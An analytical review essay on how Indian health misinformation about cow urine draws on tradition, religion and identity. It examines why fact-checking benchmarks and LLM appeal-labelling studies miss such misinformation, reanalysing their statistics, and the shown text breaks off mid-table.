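*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counted persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers reviewed between January 2019 and April 2024. The claims came from 236 organisations and were in 51 languages. Fact-checkers rated about three quarters of them false or misleading. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each claim in its original language and described up to five tactics in it. This produced about 28,000 different descriptions, which two researchers merged into 48 strategies.

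| Strategy | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | 64.7% |
| Appeal to authority | 50.2% |
| Appeal to fear | 30.0% |
| False attribution (citing a reputable source for something false) | 23.7% |
| Bandwagon effect (many people believe it) | 11.2% |
| Appeal to nationalism | 2.5% |
| Appeal to tradition | 1.6% |
| Appeal to identity | 1.3% |
| Appeal to nature | 0.9% |

Authority is everywhere in these claims, while tradition and identity are rare. At 1.6%, tradition appears in roughly 3,400 of them.

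The authority statistic covers any "figure of authority or someone with perceived power". A false quotation from a prime minister would count, and nearly 30% of the claims were about politics. The statistic doesn't separate experts from gurus, so it can't be used to estimate how common traditional authority is.

The low figures for tradition and identity probably understate how often people meet these appeals. Fact-checkers choose newsworthy claims, so their records leave out a remedy that a grandmother recommends at home. The records also contain only the text of a claim, which is usually much shorter than the message it came from. If a speaker in a video recites a verse, greets fellow Hindus and then says that cow urine cures Covid, the record may include only the claim about cow urine. GPT-4o might also have missed some appeals, since models may not be able to label them reliably.

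The mix of persuasion strategies differs by language. The researchers grouped appeals to identity with nationalism, scapegoating, prejudice and other "us against them" strategies. This group appeared in 13.9% of Hindi claims, the highest share among the eight most common languages, compared with 7.1% of all claims. Much of it may be hostility to outsiders rather than pride in old remedies. Claims in the group also contained unverified or invented information about one and a half times as often as the researchers' baseline predicted. The published breakdown gives no separate figure for appeals to tradition in Hindi, because it groups them with cherry-picking and several other strategies.

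All these numbers describe what people put into false claims. Guo and colleagues say they did not measure how much any strategy changes belief, so a rare appeal could still be persuasive.

### Corrections from the Bhagavad Gita

Chauchard and Badrinathan come closer to measuring effects. They recruited 1,600 Hindu adults from an online panel in India during the pandemic. (The published paper dates the survey to 2021, but the draft dates it to November 2020.) Like Indian internet users in general, the participants were more likely than the general population to be educated, wealthy, male and upper-caste, and to support the BJP.

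The researchers first measured how religious people were, using eight questions about everyday practice, including how often they prayed and fasted and whether they would consult an astrologer before fixing a wedding date. Participants also judged 12 headlines about Covid, six on conspiracy theories and six on medicine, with four false and two true headlines in each set. On average they judged 6.02 of the 12 correctly, about what guessing would produce. More than half of them believed each false headline.

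The most religious participants got about 4.5 headlines right, compared with about 9 for the least religious, according to a model fitted to the answers. The link between being more religious and scoring lower remained after accounting for which party people supported. People who would be upset if a friend married a Muslim also scored lower.

This correlation has several possible explanations. Religious belief might make people more receptive to false claims. Religious people might also belong to more of the WhatsApp groups where such claims circulate, as the researchers themselves suggest. Or the most religious participants may have been more willing to agree with whatever they read. Someone who called every headline accurate would have scored 4, by getting the 4 true ones right and the 8 false ones wrong, which is close to the most religious group's 4.5. Chauchard and Badrinathan also accept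 that they can't fully separate religion from party support, because the more religious participants were more likely to support the BJP. The correlation supports little more than the claim that religious practice and poor judgement of these headlines went together in this sample.

The experiment is better evidence about causes, because chance decided what each person saw. Participants read screenshots of an invented WhatsApp conversation in one of five versions:

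- **Placebo:** a chat about a neutral topic such as wildlife or sport.
- **Standard correction:** one user posts a false claim and another simply says that it is incorrect.
- **Scripture:** the second user corrects the claim and adds a verse from the Bhagavad Gita or the Mahabharata about truth or about not slandering others, with Hindu imagery.
- **Scripture and a Hindu group norm:** the same, but the chat has the name of a Hindu group and the second user says that members should verify doubtful information before posting it.
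- **Scripture and a BJP group norm:** the same again, with the name of a BJP group.

Each person read the same version of two conversations, one about a conspiracy theory and one about the medical claim that homeopathy and Ayurveda can cure Covid. After each conversation, they judged the six headlines on that subject.

Badrinathan and Chauchard report in their draft that the placebo group judged 2.63 of the 6 conspiracy headlines correctly and 2.87 of the 6 medical ones. The table shows their estimates of how many more each of the other groups got right. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, meaning one so large that chance alone would rarely produce it.

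| Version | Conspiracy headlines | Medical headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Standard correction | +0.26* | +0.20 |
| Scripture | +0.50* | +0.19 |
| Scripture and a Hindu group norm | +0.33* | +0.34* |
| Scripture and a BJP group norm | +0.47* | +0.33* |

Every correction helped with conspiracy theories. The one that used only scripture helped most, and was the only one that clearly beat the standard correction. Unlike the standard correction, the versions with scripture also improved people's judgement of conspiracy headlines that nobody had corrected.

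With medical claims, scripture worked only when the researchers combined it with a group norm. They suggest that a reminder to tell the truth was enough to weaken belief in Covid conspiracy theories because those theories were new. Home remedies are much older, families pass them down, and a person who doubts them in public may worry about what others will think. The researchers' explanation implies that she needs to see that her group would accept the doubt.

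That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the significance asterisks. On medical headlines, the gap between scripture alone and scripture with a Hindu group norm is 0.15 of a headline, plus or minus about 0.23, so it could easily be chance. Neither group version did significantly better than the standard correction. The published paper calls the result for scripture alone a "precise null", but in the draft that estimate is almost identical to the one for the standard correction and not far below the two that were statistically significant. A larger experiment might find that all four corrections help a little with medical claims.

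No group saw the norm without the scripture, so we can't tell how much the norm would have achieved alone. The researchers had expected scripture to work best on the most religious participants, but it moved people about equally however often they prayed or fasted. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use scripture, but it casts some doubt on the theory that scripture works by appealing to devotion.

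Chauchard and Badrinathan conclude that religion and belief in misinformation are causally related. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that certain corrections improved people's answers shortly after they read them. A verse from the Gita could weaken a belief that had nothing to do with the Gita, so the improvement doesn't show that religion led people to believe the false claims. To avoid misleading people during a pandemic, the researchers never showed anyone a conversation in which a false claim went uncorrected. This was responsible, but it meant they couldn't measure how much a religious appeal adds to a false claim's persuasiveness.

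### The same doctor after a different greeting

In the other Indian experiment, Armand and colleagues sent two recorded voice messages to people's own phones in nearly 4,000 households in the slums of Lucknow and Kanpur between October 2020 and January 2021. About 79% of the people were Hindu and 21% Muslim. Each recording began with a local person who said either "namaste", a Hindu greeting, or "salam alaykum", a Muslim one, followed by an otherwise identical introduction. Some people then heard doctors, who never revealed their own religion, recommend masks, hand-washing and distance. The doctors also rejected two popular beliefs, that a vegetarian diet protects against Covid and that Indians are naturally resilient to it. Other people heard gossip about Bollywood stars instead.

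In the working paper *Social proximity and misinformation* (Armand, Augsburg and colleagues, 2023), people who answered the call listened to about 7 seconds more of the doctors' message if the greeting came from their own religion. People who were sent the doctors' message reported following the advice slightly more than people who were sent the gossip, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Within the doctors' group, people sent a matching greeting reported following the advice more than those sent a greeting from the other religion, by 0.09 standard deviations, so nearly all of the benefit came from calls with a matching greeting.

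The listening times are the weaker result, because people with a matching greeting were slightly less likely to pick up, and those who did may have been unusually interested. The comparison of behaviour avoids this problem by including everyone who was sent a message, but it relies on what people said about themselves two weeks later.

The old beliefs about protection were harder to change, and the doctors' messages had no clear effect on them overall. A matching greeting lowered agreement that vegetarianism protects against Covid by 1.6 percentage points, but this result was no longer convincing once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. People who were sent the messages also became 2.3 percentage points less likely to say that they often check whether information is true. The researchers suspect that hearing from doctors made people more confident in dismissing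 false claims without checking. That shortcut is sensible when the doctors are right, but it would be dangerous if the speaker were the man with the patent certificate.

In the study's survey, interviewers read out statements such as "If you are vegetarian, you do not need to worry about the coronavirus" and attributed them at random to someone with a typical Hindu or Muslim name. The doctors' messages reduced agreement by 1.6 percentage points when the name came from the other religion, but had no effect when it came from the respondent's own. Adding a greeting from the respondent's own religion to the messages lowered agreement with people of that religion by 2.3 points, compared with a greeting from the other religion. People seem to have needed a signal from their own religious group before they became less willing to agree with its members.

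Agreement on the same question was similar whichever speaker the interviewers named, so a name from a person's own religion did little by itself to make a false statement more believable. This is a reason for caution about how much identity persuades people. However, the interviewers also told people that the statements were matters of opinion, which may have reduced any difference, and a stranger's name read out over the phone is a poor substitute for a trusted relative.

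## Why fact-checking benchmarks miss it

Automated fact-checking examines claims and mostly ignores people's reasons for believing them. Researchers score and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with agreed answers. A model can do well on the main fact-checking benchmarks and still be bad at recognising culturally embedded misinformation, because the people who build the benchmarks remove much of it before testing.

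### From a claim to a verdict

Most fact-checking systems follow four steps that resemble what journalists do:

1. Pick out a claim and rewrite it so that it makes sense by itself. "We have 21 million unemployed", for instance, needs a country and a date.
2. Decide whether it is worth checking. Opinions and predictions usually go no further.
3. Retrieve evidence from an encyclopedia, a collection of documents or the open web.
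4. Give a verdict, such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence".

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) applied this design in 2018 to more than 185,000 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia sentences. A system has to check each claim against Wikipedia. The false claims are altered versions of real sentences. For example, one might place the mouth of the Ganges in the Arabian Sea. The test leaves out the first two steps because every item is already a clearly stated claim that someone chose. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) note that the wording of a claim often sways models trained on benchmarks like FEVER.

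Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) objected in *AVeriTeC* that such claims are unlike the ones journalists check. Their own benchmark has 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Paid annotators took the main claims from each fact-checking article, wrote the questions a checker would need to answer, and answered them from web pages published before the claim, as far as the search tool could ensure this. Another annotator, who hadn't seen the article, then reached a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If that verdict differed from the first annotator's, new annotators tried again, and the researchers discarded any claim they still disagreed on.

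AVeriTeC has a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which covers technically true claims that mislead by leaving out context, and claims on which sources disagree. But only 6.3% of the 1,000 test claims have this verdict, while 62% are "refuted".

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) describes a competition that followed, and researchers have kept building systems for the benchmark since. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares several of them on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, which teams use while building a system. Without any evidence, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 53.2% of the claims. The paper's own system, which runs on the small model Qwen3-4B, did best with 76.4%. HerO, which runs on Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B and uses web articles supplied with the benchmark, got 75.2%.

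A program that always answered "refuted" would score 61%, the share of claims in the development set with that verdict. A system that never used the cherry-picking verdict could still score 92.4%. Newer models would presumably do better, but even one that scored above 90% could be getting every half-truth wrong.

### Three sentences about cow urine

Suppose a system receives the transcript of the man with the patent certificate. It picks out the claim that someone has patented the use of cow urine in cancer medicines, which is clearly worth checking. A search finds the 2002 American patent, so the system labels the claim "supported". It never extracts the implied claim that cow urine treats cancer, because the speaker doesn't state it in that sentence.

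AVeriTeC's cherry-picking verdict would fit this claim better, but a system will reach it only if it asks whether the medicine works. The benchmark's annotators worked from a journalist's article, and a journalist would probably have raised that question. A new video has no such article, so the system has to generate the question itself.

The benchmark's scoring rewards this only if an annotator thought of it first. It compares the system's questions and answers with the annotators' list:

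u = (1/|Y|) × max Σ f(ŷ, y) × X(ŷ, y)

Here Y is the annotators' list, y is an item on it and ŷ is an item from the system. The function f measures how similar their wording is, and X is 1 if the scoring program pairs them and 0 if it doesn't. The program chooses the pairing that gives the highest total. A system whose score falls below a set threshold gets no credit, even for a correct verdict. A system therefore gains points for asking whether any trial had shown a benefit only if the annotators asked that too, rather than checking only with the patent office.

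The benchmark might have excluded the patent claim, because Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded claims that depend on images and the speaker's proof is a certificate shown on screen. They also mention that other researchers had found claims with hidden reasoning difficult. For example, "COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks" is hard to check without knowing that the claimant believed vaccine makers need a chemical extracted from sharks. The patent clip also relies on an unstated inference, that a patented product is a proven one.

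Another speaker recommends cow urine "because it reduces phlegm and wind". This looks like a factual claim about the body, but a search of medical journals will find little that matches these Ayurvedic categories, while a search of the open web may well find Ayurvedic sites that agree with him. The verdict could be "not enough evidence" or "supported", depending on which sources the system can use. A good system would check the rest of his sentence, about high cholesterol and fatty liver, separately. But that would remove the link made by "because", which may be what persuades a viewer who thinks in Ayurvedic terms.

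The last sentence is devotional: "The cow is our mother." Khan and colleagues searched YouTube for the hashtag #gomata, which means "mother cow", so the idea is familiar in these videos. A fact-checking system will rightly drop this sentence at the second step, because marking it false would be wrong and insulting. But a viewer who has just heard it may be readier to believe the sentence about cholesterol that follows, and checking claims one at a time doesn't record this connection.

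### What a high score shows

The argument that benchmark scores are a poor guide to culturally embedded misinformation has four premises:

1. A benchmark score shows how often a system gives the right verdict on the kinds of claim in the benchmark.
2. Benchmark builders keep explicit claims that written evidence can settle, and remove most of the rest.
3. Culturally embedded misinformation persuades mainly through implied claims, devotional language and the standing of the speaker.
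4. Skill at checking explicit claims doesn't guarantee skill at recognising the other material.

If these hold, a high score doesn't show that a system can handle culturally embedded misinformation.

Saju and colleagues began with about 87,400 claims from fact-checkers and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge whether each contained enough information to assess. They removed nearly 20,000 claims (23%) that didn't, then another 5,204 that depended on pictures or video. The models they tested had to answer "true" or "false" or give no verdict, so the researchers counted "partly false/misleading" claims as false. Under this rule, a model that called the patent claim true would probably lose a point, which seems fair. But a model could also earn the point by rejecting any claim about cow urine, without detecting that a patent doesn't prove a cure.

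Some newer schemes record more than whether a claim is true. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) sorts cancer misinformation on Reddit along at least seven dimensions, including topic. "Morality, religion & ideology" and unproven or alternative treatments are separate topics, but annotators must choose one dominant topic for each post. A post that recommends gomutra for a tumour because the cow is sacred belongs under both. It would probably be filed under treatments, which would leave the religious reason unrecorded.

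There is less evidence for the fourth premise. Language models that are good at one task are often good at others, so one that is very good at checking claims may also be good at seeing what a video implies. Saju and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's odds of a correct answer were about half as high for "partly false/misleading" claims as for plainly false ones. This suggests that the two skills are partly separate, at least in a model that is now very old. The conclusion needs little more evidence than this, because it concerns only what we can infer from a score. A model with a high score might still be excellent at recognising cultural appeals.

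Khan and colleagues write that models "systematically misread" the way debunkers in these videos use traditional language, and connect this to benchmarks built mostly from Western, English-language material. They had models pick out traditional terms, scientific terms and intensifiers (words such as "completely"). They did not score any model on a benchmark or ask one whether a video was misinformation, so their claim is an untested prediction.

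The third premise is the easiest to challenge. Munir and colleagues found that promoters mostly say outright that the remedy works. If a promoter calls cow urine "a permanent solution to constipation" in a video, a fact-checking system can check that claim and flag the video without interpreting the rest, including any Sanskrit or references to the sacred cow.

This objection is probably right for many of the videos, but how far it holds depends partly on which verdicts a benchmark permits. Nobody has properly tested whether cow urine cures constipation, so under AVeriTeC's scheme the verdict would probably be "not enough evidence", and a platform that acts only on "refuted" would do nothing. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, gave their models a single answer for claims that are "refuted or unsupported". That rule would reject nearly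 every promised cure, but it would also reject a lot of harmless traditional advice, which is a reason to reserve it for claims about serious illness.

The objection is also stronger for long videos than for short clips, because a ten-minute talk gives a system many chances to find a checkable falsehood, while a 20-second clip of the patent certificate may contain none. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the cow-urine videos make at least one claim that an ordinary fact-checker would reject. A doctor could check 30 transcripts, the number in Khan and colleagues' collection, in a few days, and the count would show how much of the problem existing methods already solve.

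### Checking statements that are literally true

Some recent work does deal with implied meaning. Chan and colleagues show how logic-based checkers can accept misleading sentences. Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. Because "A" entails "A or B" in logic, the checker will also accept "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%". Readers of that sentence conclude that other countries might face higher tariffs, which the verified fact doesn't support.

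Their remedy is "claim expansion". A language model lists the conclusions that people would be likely to draw from a claim, and the system checks each of them:

score = conclusions that the system can verify / conclusions listed

For the patent clip, a model might list four conclusions: that a patent office examined the invention, that it found the medicine effective, that cow urine treats cancer, and that doctors can prescribe it. If only the first is true, the score is 0.25 and the clip's claim looks suspicious, even though it is literally true.

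The idea addresses the weakness in the first step of fact-checking by extracting what the speaker left unsaid. But Chan and colleagues only propose it and report no experiment. They accept that models may generate irrelevant conclusions or show bias against minorities. Their examples also depend on small words such as "or" and "if". To infer what a patent or a Sanskrit name suggests, the model would need information about the intended audience.

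Chan and colleagues consider the objection that people who spread misinformation don't bother with logically sound claims, since plain assertions persuade better. They reply that AI systems could learn to write sound but misleading claims that pass logical filters. The patent clip is a simpler reply, because a human promoter has already found a true statement that misleads people.

In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media before they click. For each preview, a model described what a reader would understand from the preview alone and then from the whole article, and labelled the preview misleading if the difference was large. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this separately, and the researchers kept only the 6,000 previews on which the two models agreed, half of them misleading. Three human annotators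 checked the 1,000 previews in the test set and agreed with more than 94% of the labels.

The researchers then tested open models, meaning ones that anyone can download, with the full article available for comparison.

| Model | Share of misleading previews it caught | Share of its "misleading" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0% | none given |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 89% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 69% |
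| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% |
| OMGuard (Qwen3-VL-8B with extra training) | 88% | 84% |

LLaVA called every preview acceptable, so it scored 50% without detecting any misleading ones. The "thinking" version of the small Qwen model, which reasons at length before it answers, caught many more misleading previews than the ordinary version but also wrongly flagged more acceptable ones. The researchers built their own system, OMGuard, by training the small model to explain the difference between the two readings, and it matched the overall accuracy of a model almost 30 times its size. So the low scores of small models reflect their training at least as much as any fixed limit on their ability.

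These results are encouraging, but the task was easier than judging the patent clip. Li and colleagues kept only the previews on which two models agreed, which left out the doubtful cases. Every preview also came with an article that supplied the missing context, whereas there is no fuller version of the patent clip in which the speaker explains that no trial has shown a benefit.

OmiGraph, a system presented in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), looks for context missing from an article by gathering other news on the same subject from the previous three days. It splits this news into short segments, and a language model suggests why the article might have left each one out, for example to play down a political motive. Adding this information to existing misinformation detectors raised their F1 scores by an average of 5.4% across an English and a Chinese dataset.

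Comparing reports works when others contain what the first one omits. Of the 30 cow-urine videos that Khan and colleagues collected, 24 promote the remedy. A system that compared one promoter's video mostly with those of other promoters would find that they mention the same patent and also leave out trials. It would need to search medical sources instead, and to identify trials as the evidence to look for.

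### Languages and places

Khan and colleagues, like Garg and Fetzer, appear to misreport a review of 519 health evaluations of language models between 2022 and 2024. They cite it for the claim that 95% of the evaluations were in English, but the review did not report languages. It sorted studies by their data, tasks, measures and medical specialties, and its 95% is the share of studies that measured accuracy.

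Existing evaluations of language models probably do concentrate on English. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review of 187 studies, found only 24 (12.8%) that tested models in more than one language. Ophthalmology is a narrow field, however, and some of the other studies may have used a single language other than English. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* also says that existing evaluations have concentrated on English, but it gives no count.

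In one of the broader tests, Garg and Fetzer took 1,975 nutrition and health claims authorised by British and European regulators, had GPT-4o-mini translate them into other languages, and asked seven models whether the evidence supported each one. Average accuracy was about 97% in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. It was also relatively low in Hindi.

All of these claims were true, so a program that answered "supported" every time would have scored 100% in every language. Models scored lower in Persian and Hindi than in English because they rejected more true claims, but the test didn't measure whether they would also accept more false ones, which matters most for misinformation. The claims were also machine-translated, and a Hindi version of a European food regulation is nothing like the way people in Lucknow talk about health.

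In a second test, the same models judged 9,088 true and false American public-health claims in English, with error rates from about 28% to 44%. They did best on Covid and worst on general health topics and scientific abstracts. Garg and Fetzer suggest that AI companies worked hard on Covid myths during the pandemic and did less about other subjects. If so, a good score on one health topic is weak evidence of performance on another, even within one language. Garg and Fetzer also left out claims labelled "unproven" or "mixture", where most of the cow-urine claims would belong. Their introduction mentions the Indian minister who praised cow urine as a cancer cure, but they state that culturally specific remedies are outside the study's scope. They tested models including GPT-4.1 and several small open ones, but left out reasoning models such as GPT-5 because of the cost.

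*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 20,435 true and false items on Chinese fact-checking sites. Of its seven subject areas, culture had the highest accuracy averaged over 11 models (82.8%) but the lowest F1 (60.0%). This is because 1,246 of the 1,569 culture items are true. Calling all of them true would give an accuracy of 79.4%, slightly below the models' average.

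The small model Qwen-2.5-7B shows how misleading accuracy can be here. Its accuracy on culture was 82.8%, the same as the average, but its F1 was just 27.6%. A model that caught 52 of the 323 false items and called everything else true would get almost exactly those two scores, so Qwen-2.5-7B probably missed about five of every six false items.

"Culture" in CANDY is a subject area, so an item can be about culture without appealing to anyone's heritage. For example, models answered only 19 of 100 questions about the traditional lunar calendar correctly, but this shows a gap in knowledge and arithmetic. A model that calculated every festival date correctly could still accept a false claim because a religious figure made it.

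Unlike most benchmarks, CANDY evaluates the models' explanations as well as their verdicts. The most common flaw was fabrication, found in 1,703 of 4,891 flawed explanations. In one case, a model confirmed an invented story about a butcher who killed 12 people in Jilin Province and cited a nonexistent police report. Such an answer adds its own false appeal to authority, but a benchmark that scores only verdicts would record only that it was wrong.

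### The missing comparison

No study appears to have scored the same models on both ordinary and culturally embedded misinformation. The closest is a master's thesis by Belanger (2026), which compares how well language models detect misinformation in social media posts from news organisations and in posts by ordinary users. Belanger argues that widely used datasets contain so much news material that they hide poor performance on users' own posts. However, this argument concerns who wrote a post, not whether the post appeals to tradition or identity.

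The claim that models do worse on culturally embedded misinformation is therefore an inference from what benchmark builders leave out and from models' weaker results on half-truths and in some languages. It may well be correct, but nobody has measured the gap, and it could be small for the strongest current models.

A benchmark could measure this failure without much difficulty by keeping a medical claim the same and changing only how it is presented. One version might say that cow urine distillate cures fatty liver, and another might say so after a verse of scripture and a mention of what our grandparents knew. If a model rejected the first and accepted the second, the cultural framing would be the likely cause. The test would also need true statements in devotional language, because otherwise a model that distrusted every mention of scripture would get a perfect score. Comparing scores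 on English political claims with scores on Hindi videos about gomutra (cow urine) would be a poor test, because the language, length and subject would all differ too.

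## Labelling the appeals in a text

A model that misjudges whether a claim is true might still be able to explain how the claim persuades people. The sentence "The old texts praise cow urine, so it will clear your jaundice" offers tradition as a reason to believe in a cure. "The old texts praise cow urine, though scholars argue about which illnesses they meant" mentions the same texts without promising a cure. A model that looked only for surface markers, such as the reference to old texts, would label both sentences as appeals to tradition. To tell them apart, it has to work out which claim the tradition is supposed to support and whether the speaker offers any other reason to believe it.

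Models look very good at labelling appeals in some studies and poor in others. Much of the difference comes from how strictly the researchers defined an appeal and whether people marked the text themselves or only checked the model's labels.

### A hundred videos and 14 appeals

Munir and colleagues collected 100 YouTube videos about cow urine in English, Hindi and Urdu, a little over seven hours in total. Speech-recognition software transcribed them, getting about 6.5% of the words wrong in a sample that people checked, and GPT-4 translated whatever was not in English. The researchers gave six models each transcript, along with one-line definitions of 14 appeals, and told them to return the whole transcript unchanged except for a tag after every sentence or phrase that made one of the appeals.

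The translation may have made labelling easier. GPT-4 translated the Hindi into English under instructions to preserve its cultural nuances, so it had already interpreted a speaker's allusions before the labelling models saw them. The results therefore apply to English text about an Indian subject, and a model might do worse on the original Hindi.

Four people then marked "agree" or "disagree" for labels that the models had produced. The paper reports 2,471 judged labels, but its tables add up to about 2,945. The models' average rates per transcript imply that they produced roughly 5,800 labels, so people seem to have judged no more than about half of them.

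| Appeal | Labels judged | Mean acceptance | Consensus acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action | 365 | 0.970 | 0.957 |
| Efficacy (the remedy works) | 627 | 0.968 | 0.956 |
| Tradition or religion | 431 | 0.955 | 0.923 |
| Scientific jargon | 374 | 0.888 | 0.852 |
| Authority | 427 | 0.855 | 0.781 |
| Moral obligation | 24 | 0.833 | 0.650 |
| Othering ("us" against "them") | 45 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
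| Celebrity endorsement | 30 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Rebuttal | 120 | 0.792 | 0.650 |

Acceptance is the share of labels that the judges agreed with. The consensus figure appears to count only labels that the judges jointly accepted, so it is lower than the mean for most appeals. But it is higher for othering and celebrity endorsement, which would be impossible if both figures covered the same labels and every judge had to agree. Also, 0.650 of 24 labels is 15.6, which is not a whole number. The consensus figures probably cover a smaller set of labels, and neither column is very informative for the rarest appeals.

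Tradition scores very well on both measures. Rebuttal and moral obligation score worst on the consensus measure, partly because the human judges often disagreed about them too. The judges gave the same answer on 94.6% of tradition labels, compared with 68.6% for rebuttal and 66.7% for moral obligation. The prompt defined rebuttal as rejecting, dismissing or minimising "opposing evidence". A doctor who says that no trial has ever shown a benefit is rejecting a claim, but it isn't clear whether she is also rejecting evidence.

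### The appeals that models missed

Acceptance measures only precision, because nobody in the cow-urine study marked every appeal in the transcripts. A model that labelled only one of ten appeals to tradition could have an acceptance of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1.

The results still strongly suggest that some models missed many appeals. People accepted 90.1% of the 152 GPT-4o labels they judged and 91.1% of the 1,038 from GPT-5, or about 137 and 946 labels. If these came from the same transcripts, GPT-4o found about 14% as many appeals as GPT-5. The true share could be somewhat higher, because GPT-5 may have put several tags on what GPT-4o treated as one appeal. Even so, although most of its labels were right, GPT-4o probably missed most of the appeals.

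Munir and colleagues recommend GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which apply few labels, for work where precision matters most. The mean figures don't support this, since these two models had the lowest mean acceptance of the six, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.930 with five times as many judged labels as GPT-4o. GPT-4o does rank first on consensus, but its mean and consensus figures are identical, as they would be if only one person had judged its labels.

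A judge who sees a label is also likely to be more generous than one who has to find the appeal unaided. The label "appeal to authority" looks reasonable beside a sentence about a professor, even if the judge would never have marked that sentence. The judges' overall agreement of 90.1% does little to rule this out. Two judges who each accepted 92% of labels at random would agree 85% of the time, so kappa would be about (0.901 − 0.853)/(1 − 0.853), or 0.33. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer is yes, so this value doesn't show that the judging was bad, but judges could easily reach 90.1% agreement without much care.

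Two of the same models look much less precise when their answers are checked against labels people have already made. Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, asked models which of 14 propaganda techniques appeared in a news article and compared their answers with those of trained annotators. GPT-4o's precision was 0.50 and GPT-4.1's was 0.54, whereas judges had accepted 0.90 and 0.92 of their cow-urine labels. The tasks differ in other ways, and the published prompt doesn't define the techniques, so the method of checking can't explain the whole gap.

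Because the annotators had marked the articles in full, Creanga and colleagues could also measure recall. When they asked GPT-4.1 to explain its choices, it caught 95% of the techniques, but only 37% of its answers were right. With a plain prompt, Claude 3 Opus caught 41%, and 64% of its answers were right. GPT-4o caught 73%, which is surprising because it labelled so little in the cow-urine transcripts, possibly because here it only had to list techniques rather than reprint a whole transcript with tags. How much a model labels seems to depend heavily on what the prompt asks for.

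The models tested were especially weak at labelling appeals to authority and popularity. Across 11 models, F1 reached 0.95 for loaded language and 0.69 for flag-waving (appeals to group pride), but no model exceeded 0.43 for appeals to authority or 0.21 for bandwagon appeals (appeals to popularity). Most of these models are now old, and the newest is Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How the choice of model changes the finding

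Missed labels also affect conclusions about the videos. Munir and colleagues report that promoters rely on efficacy, tradition and calls to action, while debunkers rely on authority, rebuttal and scientific jargon. They tested this separately with each model's labels, using the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the videos by how densely they use a group of appeals and checks whether one side tends to rank higher.

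The test produces a number, U, which is easier to read as a percentage. The published shares are consistent with 80 promoting and 19 debunking videos (one short of 100), or 1,520 possible pairs (80 × 19). Dividing U by 1,520 gives the percentage of pairs in which the video expected to rank higher does so, with ties counting as half. If the two groups didn't differ, this would be about 50%. An asterisk marks a result with p below 0.05.

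| Labels from | Promoting video uses more "promoter" appeals | Debunking video uses more "debunker" appeals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 66%* |
| GPT-4.1 | 62%* | 65%* |
| GPT-5 | 68%* | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68%* | 62% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 63%* | 69%* |

Only the labels from GPT-4.1 and Mistral Medium 3 support both halves of the finding. A researcher who had used only GPT-4 would have found no significant difference, and one who had used only GPT-5 would have concluded that promoters have a distinctive style but debunkers don't.

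GPT-4 and GPT-4o averaged fewer than four labels per transcript, so many videos must have had no labels of a given kind. Videos with tied counts add no information to the test. With only 19 debunking videos, a few missed labels can also change the result.

GPT-5 has the opposite problem. The researchers counted jargon as a debunker's appeal, although it was more than twice as dense in the promoting videos (0.409 labels per 100 words, against 0.181). Authority, rebuttal and jargon together total 0.839 for debunking videos and 0.785 for promoting ones, which is nearly the same. Without jargon, the totals are 0.658 and 0.376. GPT-5 applied the jargon label about ten times as often as GPT-4o did, so including jargon probably affected GPT-5's result the most.

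The general contrast is plausible, and all 12 percentages differ in the expected direction. But running 12 tests makes it more likely that some results are significant by chance, and none would meet the strictest common correction, which requires p below about 0.004. That correction is too severe here because all the tests use the same videos. Still, anyone reporting how two groups persuade should check whether the finding holds with more than one labelling model.

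### An expert with evidence and an expert without

In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) don't label a passage on the marker alone. They look for "cognitive bias triggers", passages that exploit a reader's mental shortcuts, and define each of nine triggers by its effect on the reader. Their annotation codebook illustrates one trigger, authority bias, with two invented sentences about a Dr Helena Marsh. In the first, she is "a leading nutrition expert" who warns that a new formula could be devastating for children. In the second, she led a study in The Lancet and reports 12% more adverse outcomes, with a sample of 4,200.

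Both sentences quote a doctor with bad news, but only the warning is a trigger, because it uses her title in place of evidence. The other sentence describes a study, so a reader who doubts her can look up what she found. A cow-urine promoter could write a similar pair, with a renowned physician vouching for the distillate in one sentence and describing a laboratory result and the concentration that produced it in the other.

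Two trained annotators marked 50 English news articles on Covid, climate change, migration and the war in Ukraine, and a third person settled their disagreements. The six models were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5, Mistral Medium 3.5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4. They had to say which triggers each article contained and copy out the passages responsible. A copied passage counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the one people had marked:

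overlap = 2 × shared characters / (characters the model marked + characters people marked)

For a model to get credit, the passage it copied had to overlap with the one people marked by at least 0.5. If people marked 100 characters and the model copied 200 that included all of them, the overlap would be 200/300, or 0.67. If it copied a 400-character paragraph containing the same text, the overlap would be 0.40, too low for credit.

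| | Best model | Two annotators compared |
|---|---|---|
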